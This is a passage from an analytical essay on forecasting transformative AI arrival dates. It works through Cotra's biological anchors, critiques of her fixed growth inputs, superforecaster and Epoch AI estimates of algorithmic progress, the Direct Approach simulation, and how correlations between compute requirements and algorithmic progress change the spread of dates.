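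Cotra used fixed growth paths with rates that change over time. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years for about fifty years and then stop falling. She put the most expensive training run of 2025 at $1 billion and assumed that spending would double every two years until 2040. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra reached that pace by estimating what companies would pay for a whole project and what share of it would go to the final training run. After 2040, spending approaches a cap of 1% of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis.

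A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 0.301/T orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, so the growth rates of these inputs can be added. Until 2040, falling prices contribute 0.12 OOM a year, spending 0.15 and algorithms 0.09 to 0.15, for a total of 0.36 to 0.42. Once spending reaches its cap, the total falls to between 0.22 and 0.28.

This is enough to reproduce her median roughly by hand. Her price for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the requirement has halved every three years since 2020, algorithmic progress adds 0.5 OOM, bringing effective compute to about 10^27.1 FLOP. The median requirement, counting the 10% chance that all six anchors are too low, is about 10^35.1 FLOP, so the gap in 2025 is 8 OOM. Growth of 0.37 OOM a year closes 5.6 of these by 2040. Closing the other 2.4 takes ten more years at 0.23 OOM a year, so effective compute reaches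 the requirement around 2050. Her published median was 2052.

Because compute growth slows, each extra OOM of required compute delays arrival by 2.7 years before 2040 and by 4.3 years afterwards. A requirement 6 OOM below the median gives a date of about 2030, 20 years earlier than the median requirement does, and one 6 OOM above it gives about 2076, 26 years later than the median.

The algorithmic input was the least researched. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months. She also had a colleague's summary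 of older work on six other domains, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened these times because researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

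### Uncertainty missing from the dates

Matthew Barnett's main complaint in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* was that Cotra used point estimates for the growth inputs: prices, spending and algorithms. Her distribution for the compute requirement was more than 20 orders of magnitude wide, but her range of dates left out her uncertainty about growth. He thought a corrected range would be so wide that the report should barely change anyone's mind. Before 2020 he had believed that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he still believed this after reading the report.

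He also thought she had assumed prices would fall too fast. Prices had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he gave only a 20% chance to a lasting return to faster progress. In the hand calculation above, a halving time of 3.5 years moves the crossing from 2050 to about 2055. Cotra's own conservative settings, which change several inputs at once, gave a median of about 2100.

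Price trends have contradicted one of these objections. Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, faster than either forecaster expected. This strengthens the objection to point estimates, because two careful people disagreed about the number and the result fell outside both their guesses, so it should have had a range. Barnett expected correcting this to make the forecast later as well as wider. A commenter replied that wider uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, and so should raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030.

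Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same criticism later in 2022. He called the model overconfident because it treated the price halving time and algorithmic efficiency as single static values rather than distributions that change over time. Cotra agreed about algorithms, writing in her reply to abergal that a proper model would include "pretty wide" uncertainty about algorithmic progress and that adding it was among the most important next steps.

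Hobbhahn's adjusted version of Cotra's model also used fixed numbers, but different ones. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.8 years. He also assumed that a transformative model would need slightly less computation than the brain, where Cotra had assumed ten times more, and he gave somewhat more weight to hypotheses with lower requirements. His median date was 2036, with a 10% chance by about 2025 and a 75% chance by about 2052.

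Growth accounts for roughly half of that 16-year shift. Lowering F, the model's processing rate, by 1.5 OOM lowers the requirement for the neural network anchors by 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 OOM. In the hand calculation, that change alone moves the crossing from 2050 to about 2039. His growth rates alone move it to about 2041, and the two together move it to 2035, close to his own result. He widened his personal forecast by hand to make up for the missing uncertainty and moved the median to 2041. By the end of 2023 he had changed his mind again and thought 2030 or earlier was more likely than not.

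### The tournament forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Some questions were similar enough to the growth inputs in Cotra's model that Hadshar put the answers into the model without changing its requirement distribution. About 30 superforecasters had answered each of these questions.

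With the tournament's median inputs, the model gives a date of about 2090. Changing only the growth inputs moves the date from about 2065 with the most aggressive values to after 2100 with the most conservative. Those values correspond to a 90% confidence interval for the group's median answers. The probability that enough compute is available by 2050 is about 20% with the tournament's median inputs and about 46% with Cotra's.

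The superforecasters predicted that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years from only $35 million in 2024, and that prices would halve every 4.1 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years. The three rates add up to 0.30 OOM a year, not far below Cotra's total. At that rate, D/g would put the crossing in the 2050s.

The difference between the 2050s and 2090 probably comes from another fixed input, the ceiling that Cotra's spreadsheet puts on the total gain from algorithms under each hypothesis. If the ceiling were 2.5 OOM, for example, algorithmic progress at the superforecasters' rate would reach it in little more than a decade. Physical compute would have to supply the remaining 7 OOM, and because it grows by only 0.11 OOM a year in their forecasts, that would take until about 2090. This would also explain why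 Hadshar found that slowing the tournament's rate of algorithmic progress made little difference to the result.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The question on algorithms was about image classification up to 2030, and the question on prices was about retail chips, though large companies pay much less than retail prices. The superforecasters also didn't accept Cotra's framework. When the organisers asked them directly, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while her model gave about 35% with their inputs.

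Their spending forecast also soon proved too low. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run to date was already above the $35 million they had predicted for 2024. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, doubling every six or seven months. Hadshar identifies spending growth as the input that explains most of the difference between the tournament's dates and Cotra's, so the 2090 median has little value as a forecast. It is still useful as a test of the method, because it shows that sensible people who accepted the same requirement distribution could have arrived at dates forty years apart.

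### Growth as measured in late 2026

| Whose numbers | Compute price halves every | Spending doubles every | Algorithms halve the requirement every | Total, in OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2025 to 2040 | 2.5 years | 2 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Hobbhahn | 2.8 years | 2 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Tournament median | 4.1 years | 8.4 years | 1.6 years | 0.30 |
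| Epoch AI's measurements | 1.7 years | 0.55 years | 0.63 years | 1.19 |

The last row combines price and spending trends from November 2026 with the threefold annual algorithmic progress in Astral Codex Ten's comparison. The combined rate is slightly above the 10.7-fold rate because the measured growth of physical compute is now about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold from Epoch AI. If algorithmic progress stays at threefold, the time to close a 10-OOM gap varies only from 9.3 years at fourfold growth to 8.0 years at sixfold.

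The starting point is less clear. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the largest run need not produce the best model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points to a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the training that follows the initial run. A commenter noted that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest could have used more. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP instead of Grok 4's figure widens the gap by 0.7 OOM, or about seven months of growth at the measured rate.

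The formula D/g with today's g can't be right for gaps much above 10 OOM, and is doubtful well below that, because training costs would outgrow the world economy. A training run's cost, starting at $1 billion and growing 3.5-fold a year, would reach $1 trillion after five and a half years and $100 trillion, about the output of the world economy, after nine. At 1.19 OOM a year, effective compute would grow by about 6.6 OOM in five and a half years and 11 OOM in nine.

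There are earlier signs that growth in training compute could slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. Developers can make up the difference for a while with longer runs or a larger share of the available chips, but neither can increase forever. A fixed growth rate is a fair approximation for dates in the near future, but it gives dates that are too early for the upper half of a very wide distribution of compute requirements.

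### Recalculating with the measured rates

Cotra's forecast of physical compute has held up well. Her inputs gave 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025, slightly less than Grok 4 used. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which at threefold a year would have contributed 2.4 OOM between 2020 and 2025, compared with 0.5 in the hand calculation. About a third of the shortfall in her rate comes from her decision to lengthen the halving times. The rest was already in the image classification trend, which works out at 1.7-fold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, that trend was slow because matching AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had used up the simple improvements, while later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, such as those at the frontier.

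Correcting only the algorithmic rate moves the crossing in the hand calculation from 2050 to about 2033. Starting from Grok 4 and using the full 10.7-fold rate gives about 2031. About 15% of the probability in the six anchors lies below the effective compute of 2025. Removing it raises the median requirement by roughly one order of magnitude, which delays the crossing by a year.

Crox did a fuller recalculation in 2025, using Davidson's model. In the original model, AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gave 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. His mean across scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035 is 2030, a date that Astral Codex Ten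 attributes to Epoch AI's growth rates alone.

The savings from the two changes add up to about 13 years when each is made alone, but making both saves only about 11. This is expected from D/g, because each OOM taken off the requirement saves less time when growth is faster. The combined saving can't be divided exactly between the changes, because each one's share depends on which is made first.

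The change to the growth rates is better supported than the lower requirement. Crox took the growth rates from data, though algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than spending. The lower requirement rests on his reading of a few benchmarks and surveys, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% of research tasks was plausible. An arrival date of 2030 can't distinguish faster growth from a lower requirement, because the formula depends only on the ratio of D to g. Cotra's original growth rates would also give 2030 if the median requirement were about 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 10^35.1. The corrected model's agreement with current opinion, which Astral Codex Ten offers in its favour, is also compatible with either explanation. So the retrospectives have shown that a growth input was wrong but have not yet been able to test the requirement.

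A wide requirement distribution gives little protection against a wrong growth rate. If a forecaster facing a 10-OOM gap assumes that compute grows 3.6-fold a year when the true rate is 10.7-fold, the median date is 8.3 years too late. When the requirement has a standard deviation of 3 OOM, that error is about one and a half times the forecast's own standard deviation. With 5.5 OOM, as in the reconstruction of Cotra's six anchors, it is only 0.8 times, but the median is still 8.3 years off.

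Cotra's forecast did include dates this early, with a 10% chance by 2031. But because her growth rates were fixed, that 10% came from the possibility of a low compute requirement. She gave no probability to the scenario in which the requirement is close to her median and algorithms improve threefold a year. She did run a sensitivity analysis, and she gave readers a spreadsheet in which they could change the inputs. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal analysis with distributions for the growth rates might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed the weakness without such an analysis, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

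## Dates when growth is uncertain but independent of the requirement

Barnett and Hobbhahn wanted to replace fixed growth inputs with random ones. Each trial then draws both the gap D and the growth rate g at random, independently of each other, and divides D by g.

Suppose the gap is exactly 10 OOM and g is lognormal, with a median of 0.8 OOM a year and a 90% range from 0.4 to 1.6. The median wait is then 12.5 years, falling to 6.25 years at 1.6 OOM a year and rising to 25 at 0.4. Halving the growth rate lengthens the wait by twice as much as doubling it shortens the wait, so the distribution of dates has a longer tail on the late side. The mean wait is 13.7 years, over a year longer than the median. The skew doesn't depend on the lognormal shape. If g is instead uniform between 0.4 and 1.6, the median wait is 10 years, and the possible waits run from 6.25 to 25 years.

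The gap is usually uncertain too. In the next table, the gap has a normal distribution with a mean of 10 OOM and a standard deviation of 3 OOM. Where growth is certain, it is 0.8 OOM a year.

| What is uncertain | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Arrival within 5 years | Wait of over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 6.3 years | 12.5 years | 25 years | 1.5% | 5% |
| Gap only | 6.3 years | 12.5 years | 18.7 years | 2.3% | 0.04% |
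| Both | 4.7 years | 12.1 years | 28 years | 6% | 8% |

When growth is uncertain as well as the gap, very early and very late dates both become more likely, though the late dates gain more probability. The commenter who told Barnett that wider uncertainty should raise the chance of an early arrival was therefore right.

Uncertainty about growth also matters more for distant requirements. The same range for g gives a wait of 1.25 to 5 years for a gap of 2 OOM, and 12.5 to 50 years for a gap of 20 OOM. It therefore spreads out the arrival dates for the upper half of a wide requirement distribution much more than those for the lower half.

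All these figures assume that each trial keeps one growth rate throughout. If a simulation drew a new rate every year instead, fast and slow years would mostly cancel, and the 90% range for a 10-OOM gap would shrink to roughly 9 to 14 years. Yearly draws would make sense if the long-run trend were known and only fluctuations around it were expected, but the long-run trend in algorithmic progress is itself uncertain.

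### How uncertain measured algorithmic progress is

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and warns that the uncertainties in hardware, investment and algorithms compound. These uncertainties differ greatly in size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI both estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's uncertainty interval is narrow. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more.

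The standard historical estimate comes from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They took DeepMind's scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size and training data, and added a term that makes both inputs more effective every year. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months. The 90% interval was roughly 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to 64-fold to 1.5-fold progress a year.

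Much of the interval's width comes from the choice of equation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' preferred equation gave 3.3 to 11.3 months by itself, and pooling it with other equations that fitted about as well produced the wider interval. An earlier version of their paper reported a 95% interval of only 5 to 14 months, with the same central estimate. They also warned that their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, although no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large.

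An analyst who uses the 2-to-22-month interval in a simulation has to choose whether to sample halving times or growth rates. The median is twofold progress a year if all halving times in the interval are equally likely, but almost tenfold if all the corresponding growth rates are. A lognormal or log-uniform distribution gives the same result either way, because taking a reciprocal only changes the sign of the logarithm.

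Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use a second method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combine the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then measure how much the score rises with compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since models in one family share a training recipe. Across leading models, the score at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by the average slope within the LLaMA families, 0.168 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, gives 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year.

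Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. Using the LLaMA 2 slope alone gives fourfold progress, the LLaMA 3.1 slope gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. A low slope raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes less of the past improvement to compute, and so more to algorithms, and it makes each point of improvement equivalent to more compute.

Aaron Scher got still higher numbers in a 2025 post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. For each of several capability levels, he measured how fast the least training compute used to reach it had fallen. The median rate was 16-fold a year and his weighted average was about 60-fold, but rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter thought that spread suggested the method was unreliable. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval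 from 2-fold to 200-fold. He was measuring how quickly others catch up with an existing capability, which they can do partly by training on the outputs of the larger model that reached it first. His rate is probably too high for forecasting when the first transformative system will arrive, because its developer will have no such model to copy.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. The error bars of the published estimates ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Many trend lines are based on only a handful of models, because developers often keep training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the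 compute. Extrapolating that difference to a full year gives progress of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

Ho also listed several possible biases. One of his own papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. A critic argued that this could make the paper's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Most studies largely miss improvements made after the initial training run. Some of the measured gain may come from better data, and some may depend on how much compute developers use, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found.

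The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower. It pools four sources and comes to 2.5-fold a year (0.92 natural-log units), with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. His main source measures the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score, not to train it, so part of the disagreement is about what to measure.

The last column of the next table adds each algorithmic rate to fivefold growth in physical compute.

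| Source | Central estimate, per year | Range, per year | Time to close a 10-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64-fold | 8.7 years (4.0 to 11.6) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50-fold | 6.8 years (4.2 to 14.3) |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200-fold | 5.0 years (3.3 to 10.0) |
| Epoch AI's 2026 review | 10-fold | 2 to 50-fold | 5.9 years (4.2 to 10.0) |
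| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5-fold | 9.1 years (6.3 to 11.3) |

With Ho's 2026 interval, algorithms account for more than 99% of the variance in g, so better measurements of spending or chip prices would hardly narrow the range of dates. Physical compute still limits the delay, because fivefold growth closes the gap in 14.3 years even with no algorithmic progress. If developers can't keep up that growth, the limit disappears and the late tail can become very long.

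### The requirement in the Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a full simulation with uncertain growth. It bases its estimate of the requirement on a test of imitation instead of on the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) had set out this test a few months earlier. A judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a human expert or a language model wrote it. The better the imitation, the more the judge has to read. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model which passes for a scientist over a long enough text is at least as competent as the scientist, and that a model this competent would be transformative.

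A scaling law connects this test to compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla law predicts a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next token, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. The excess, L − E, is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. To be 90% sure, such a judge has to read about 1.76/(L − E) tokens. People are slower, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this by a human slowdown factor.

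In the simulation, the required text length is lognormal, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. An average scientific paper has about 5,600. The slowdown factor is also lognormal, with a median of 53. At the median text length of about 21,000 tokens, the excess loss must fall to 53 × 1.76/21,000, or 0.0044. Chinchilla's was a little under 0.25, more than 50 times too high. With α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, each tenfold cut in the excess loss takes 1/α + 1/β = 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so reaching the required loss would take roughly 10³⁵ FLOP.

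That multiplier of 6.5 also applies to the uncertainty. The text length has a standard deviation of 0.8 OOM and the slowdown factor 0.7. Combined, they have a standard deviation of about 1.1 OOM, which the multiplier turns into 7 OOM of compute. This is wider than the 5.5 OOM in the reconstruction of Cotra's six anchors, even though it comes from only two factors and neither looks very uncertain by itself. An advantage of the method is that experiments could narrow this uncertainty. Barnett and Besiroglu propose timing volunteers as they reveal a text word by word, which would measure the slowdown factor directly.

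Epoch AI then makes two adjustments. First, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, it lowers the probability of requirements below that level and, by a smaller amount, of those just above it. Second, because a model might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly, it treats the result as an upper bound and moves every requirement 2/7 of the way towards 10²⁵ on the logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². This second step also narrows the distribution by 2/7, without any new evidence about text lengths or judges.

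### Drawing the growth of compute

Epoch AI calls each trial a rollout. After drawing a requirement, the program draws growth rates and ceilings for the supply side. All ranges in this table are 80% intervals.

| Input | Start and growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $61 million in 2023, rising by 146% to 246% a year | 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2023, then a projection for leading chips plus gains from specialisation, typically 0.1 OOM a year | 250-fold for specialisation |
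| Algorithms | 0.24 to 0.78 OOM a year, as in computer vision, times a multiplier with a median of 0.66 | 2.2 to 12 OOM in total |

The multiplier allows for the possibility that algorithms for transformative systems improve faster or slower than those for computer vision. Combining it with the vision rate gives a median of 0.27 OOM a year, which is less than twofold, with an 80% interval from about 0.11 to 0.62. Ho's rate of tenfold a year, or 1 OOM, is well above that interval.

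The program then calculates effective compute for each year. The rollout succeeds in the first year that effective compute exceeds the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of rollouts that have succeeded by then.

With the default inputs, that share was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The 10th percentile was 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084. Epoch AI presented these as the results of extrapolating trends, not as its overall view. The year 2025 has already passed, and removing the 10% of rollouts that succeeded by then lowers the probability for 2030 from 57% to about 52%.

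The defaults changed considerably in October 2023. Before then, the interval for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, and the one for algorithmic progress was also slightly lower. Hadshar ran the model with those earlier inputs and got a median arrival date of 2036. The simulation's technical appendix still lists older values for both intervals. It also caps the gains from specialisation at the larger of two numbers, which must be a mistake for the smaller.

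### How ceilings create the long tail

The median is only four years after the 10th percentile but 55 years before the 90th. Part of this asymmetry comes from the adjustment for past training runs, which keeps almost all of the probability out of the past. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) reports that plausible changes to the text length and slowdown factor could move the median decades later, but never earlier than 2025. Dividing by an uncertain growth rate also adds some skew, but in the earlier table, where both the gap and growth were uncertain, the late side of the range was only about twice as long as the early side. Here it is nearly fourteen times as long, mainly because of the ceilings.

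If v is the value a trend would reach without a limit and l is the limit, the program uses

l × (1 − e^(−v/l)).

When v is a tenth of the limit, this reduces v by only 5%. The result is 63% of the limit when v equals the limit and 95% when v is three times the limit, so growth looks normal until shortly before it stops.

After that, spending grows only as fast as the world economy, at about 1.9% or 0.008 OOM a year. A rollout that is still 1 OOM short of its requirement at that point therefore needs about another 120 years.

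A simplified example shows how sharply this divides the rollouts. Effective compute starts at 10^25.4 FLOP in 2023. Spending adds 0.46 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, algorithms add 0.27 and hardware adds an illustrative 0.20, until each reaches its ceiling and abruptly stops growing. The ceilings for spending, algorithms and hardware are 3.4, 5.2 and 3 OOM above their 2023 levels in the middle column, and 2.4, 2.2 and 1.5 OOM above in the last column. The spending and algorithm ceilings are close to the medians of Epoch AI's distributions in the middle column and to the 10th percentiles in the last.

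| Requirement | Arrival with median ceilings | Arrival with low ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10³² FLOP | 2030 | 2092 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 2034 | after 2300 |

All six cases have the same initial growth rates. With low ceilings, effective compute stalls at 10^31.5 FLOP in 2031, so a difference of 2 orders of magnitude in the requirement changes the date by 64 years. The dates fall into two groups, one within about a decade and one that extends into later centuries, with few in between. The published results have the same pattern. The probability rises by 28 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 but by only 6 over the next fifty years.

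Growth rates matter most for the median, and ceilings matter most for the far tail. Hadshar replaced the growth rates for spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' much slower ones and kept the ceilings the same. The median arrival date moved from 2036 to 2065, and the probability of arrival by 2050 fell from 70% to 38%. The probability of arrival by 2100 fell less, from 80% to 66%, because slow growth has more time to catch up.

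The ceilings on spending and algorithms deserve more attention because little evidence supports them. Epoch AI took the ceiling on algorithms from a poll of its own staff. The simulation may also leave out other limits. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that communication delays would cap a single training run at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP on current chip clusters, because training has to process batches of data one after another. This cap is on physical FLOP, so better algorithms could still raise effective compute beyond it, and different hardware layouts could raise the cap itself. Epoch AI warned that extrapolations of this kind can overstate the chance of very late dates.

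### What the specification treats as independent

Tadepalli, who also uses a Monte Carlo simulation, draws his inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. Unrelated sources make linked measurement errors less likely, but the quantities themselves may still be linked. The Direct Approach also draws nearly all its inputs independently, and the consequences of doing so vary.

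Epoch AI lists a separate normal distribution for each of A, B, α and β in the scaling law, and mentions no correlation between them. All four come from the same training runs, as do K and α in Cotra's formula. Raising α by one standard deviation (0.05) without changing A divides the parameter term for Chinchilla by 3.5, even though DeepMind measured that model's loss directly. Drawing the four values separately therefore makes the range for the compute requirement too wide.

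A boom in AI investment would probably speed up spending, chip design and algorithmic research together. Treating their growth rates as independent therefore makes the range for g slightly too narrow. Even a perfect correlation between spending and algorithms would widen the 80% interval for their combined rate only from about 0.53 to 0.66 OOM a year, because most of the uncertainty already comes from algorithms.

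The program draws the ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress independently, so the chance that both fall in their lowest tenth is 1 in 100. If something like weak demand for AI held both down, that chance would be higher, and very late arrival dates would be more likely. The program also draws the algorithmic ceiling independently of the rate of algorithmic progress, so faster progress doesn't make a higher ceiling more likely.

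Epoch AI does link the rate of chip improvement to how long owners keep their chips. When chips improve by 30% a year, owners replace them after three years, but if improvement stopped, they would keep them for twelve. Each dollar would then buy four times as much computation over a chip's life, which would offset 0.6 orders of magnitude of the lost progress.

A rollout with a requirement of 10⁴⁰ FLOP is as likely to draw slow algorithmic progress as one with a requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP, and both draw the ceiling on total algorithmic gains from the same distribution. A rollout that combines a very high requirement with a low ceiling cannot succeed this century. Because the requirement and the ceiling are drawn independently, the probability of that combination is the product of their separate probabilities.

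## How correlation between requirements and algorithmic progress changes the dates

Arrival dates can change a great deal when the compute requirement and algorithmic progress are correlated instead of drawn independently. Suppose the gap between today's effective compute and the requirement is equally likely to be 6 or 14 OOM. Physical compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, and algorithmic progress adds either 0.25 or 0.75 OOM a year, with equal chances.

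| Gap | Algorithms add 0.25 OOM a year | Algorithms add 0.75 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 OOM | 8 years | 4.8 years |
| 14 OOM | 18.7 years | 11.2 years |

If large gaps always go with fast progress, arrival takes 8 or 11.2 years, so the chance of arrival within five years is zero. If large gaps always go with slow progress, arrival takes 4.8 or 18.7 years, and the chance is a half. If the gap and the rate of progress are independent, all four waits are equally likely, and the chance is a quarter. The forecaster's beliefs about the gap alone, and about algorithms alone, are the same in all three cases.

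### A formula for the spread of dates

A gap that is 10% larger makes the wait 10% longer, and growth that is 10% faster makes it about 10% shorter. For small errors, the proportional error in t = D/g is therefore the proportional error in D minus the proportional error in g. Squaring this difference and averaging it gives

Var(t)/t² ≈ (σ_D/D)² + (σ_a/g)² − 2ρσ_Dσ_a/(Dg).

Here a is the algorithmic part of g, σ_D and σ_a are the standard deviations of D and a, and ρ is the correlation between D and a. The formula treats the growth of physical compute as known. In the example, D is 10 ± 4 OOM and g is 1 ± 0.25 OOM a year, so the proportional errors are 0.4 for D and 0.25 for g.

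| Correlation | Standard deviation from the formula | Exact value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.5 | 3.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 0 | 4.7 years | 5.1 years |
| −0.5 | 5.7 years | 6.1 years |
| −1 | 6.5 years | 6.9 years |

If growth were fixed at exactly 1 OOM a year, the standard deviation would be 4 years. Uncertainty about growth can therefore narrow the range of dates, and in this example it does so whenever the correlation is above about 0.45. Matthew Barnett and Hobbhahn were right that fixed growth rates leave out real uncertainty, but including it widens the range only if the correlation is weak or negative.

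Correlation also changes the mean wait, from 10.7 years with independence to 9.6 with a correlation of 1 and 11.7 with a correlation of −1. A strong positive correlation can make a larger gap close sooner than a smaller one. If the gap is 9 or 11 OOM, and the larger gap comes with faster growth, the smaller gap takes 12 years to close and the larger one takes 8.8.

The formula is unreliable when the proportional errors are large. In the hand calculation with Cotra's inputs, the gap in 2025 was about 8 orders of magnitude and the requirement's standard deviation was 5.5 orders of magnitude, so a forecaster would need a simulation instead. The formula also assumes constant growth, and limits on algorithmic progress break that assumption.

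### The link in Cotra's inputs

Cotra's report already includes a positive correlation between compute requirements and algorithmic progress. She gave each hypothesis its own halving time for the compute requirement and its own limit on how far better algorithms could reduce it by 2100.

The last two columns of the next table give a date for each median requirement, based on her inputs for physical compute and the assumption that algorithmic progress stops abruptly at its limit. Under the "average settings", every hypothesis has the same rate of algorithmic progress, 0.13 OOM a year, and the same limit, 3.1 OOM, which are the weighted averages of her values.

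| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 | Halves every | Limit on the reduction | Date with its own settings | Date with average settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 2028 | 2027 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years | 2 OOM | 2035 | 2034 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 years | 3 OOM | 2043 | 2041 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 3 OOM | 2046 | 2045 |
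| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years | 4 OOM | 2065 | 2072 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years | 5 OOM | about 2100 | after 2200 |

With her weights, the correlation between the requirement and the rate of progress is about 0.5, and between the requirement and the limit about 0.6. These correlations shorten the gap between the lifetime and long-horizon dates from 45 years to 37. Most of this effect comes from the limits. Algorithmic progress for the long-horizon anchor reaches its limit of 4 OOM by the late 2040s, and after that the anchor's date depends on the size of that limit and on physical compute.

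The correlation between compute requirements and algorithmic progress is weaker than it could be, because Cotra set the maximum improvement for each hypothesis rather than for each draw. A draw of 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the medium-horizon distribution gets the same 3 orders of magnitude of possible improvement as a draw of 10³⁰ FLOP.

Her limits also look low now. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, total progress is already about 3 OOM. That equals her limit for the genome and medium-horizon anchors and exceeds her limit for the lifetime and short-horizon ones. Either the limits were too low, or much of the measured progress doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a transformative system.

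### Which way the correlation runs

The main argument for a positive correlation is that less efficient algorithms leave more room for improvement. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP as a person grows up. If the algorithms of 2020 would need 10⁴¹ FLOP for transformative AI, they are 17 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. If they would need 10²⁸ FLOP, the gap is only 4 orders of magnitude.

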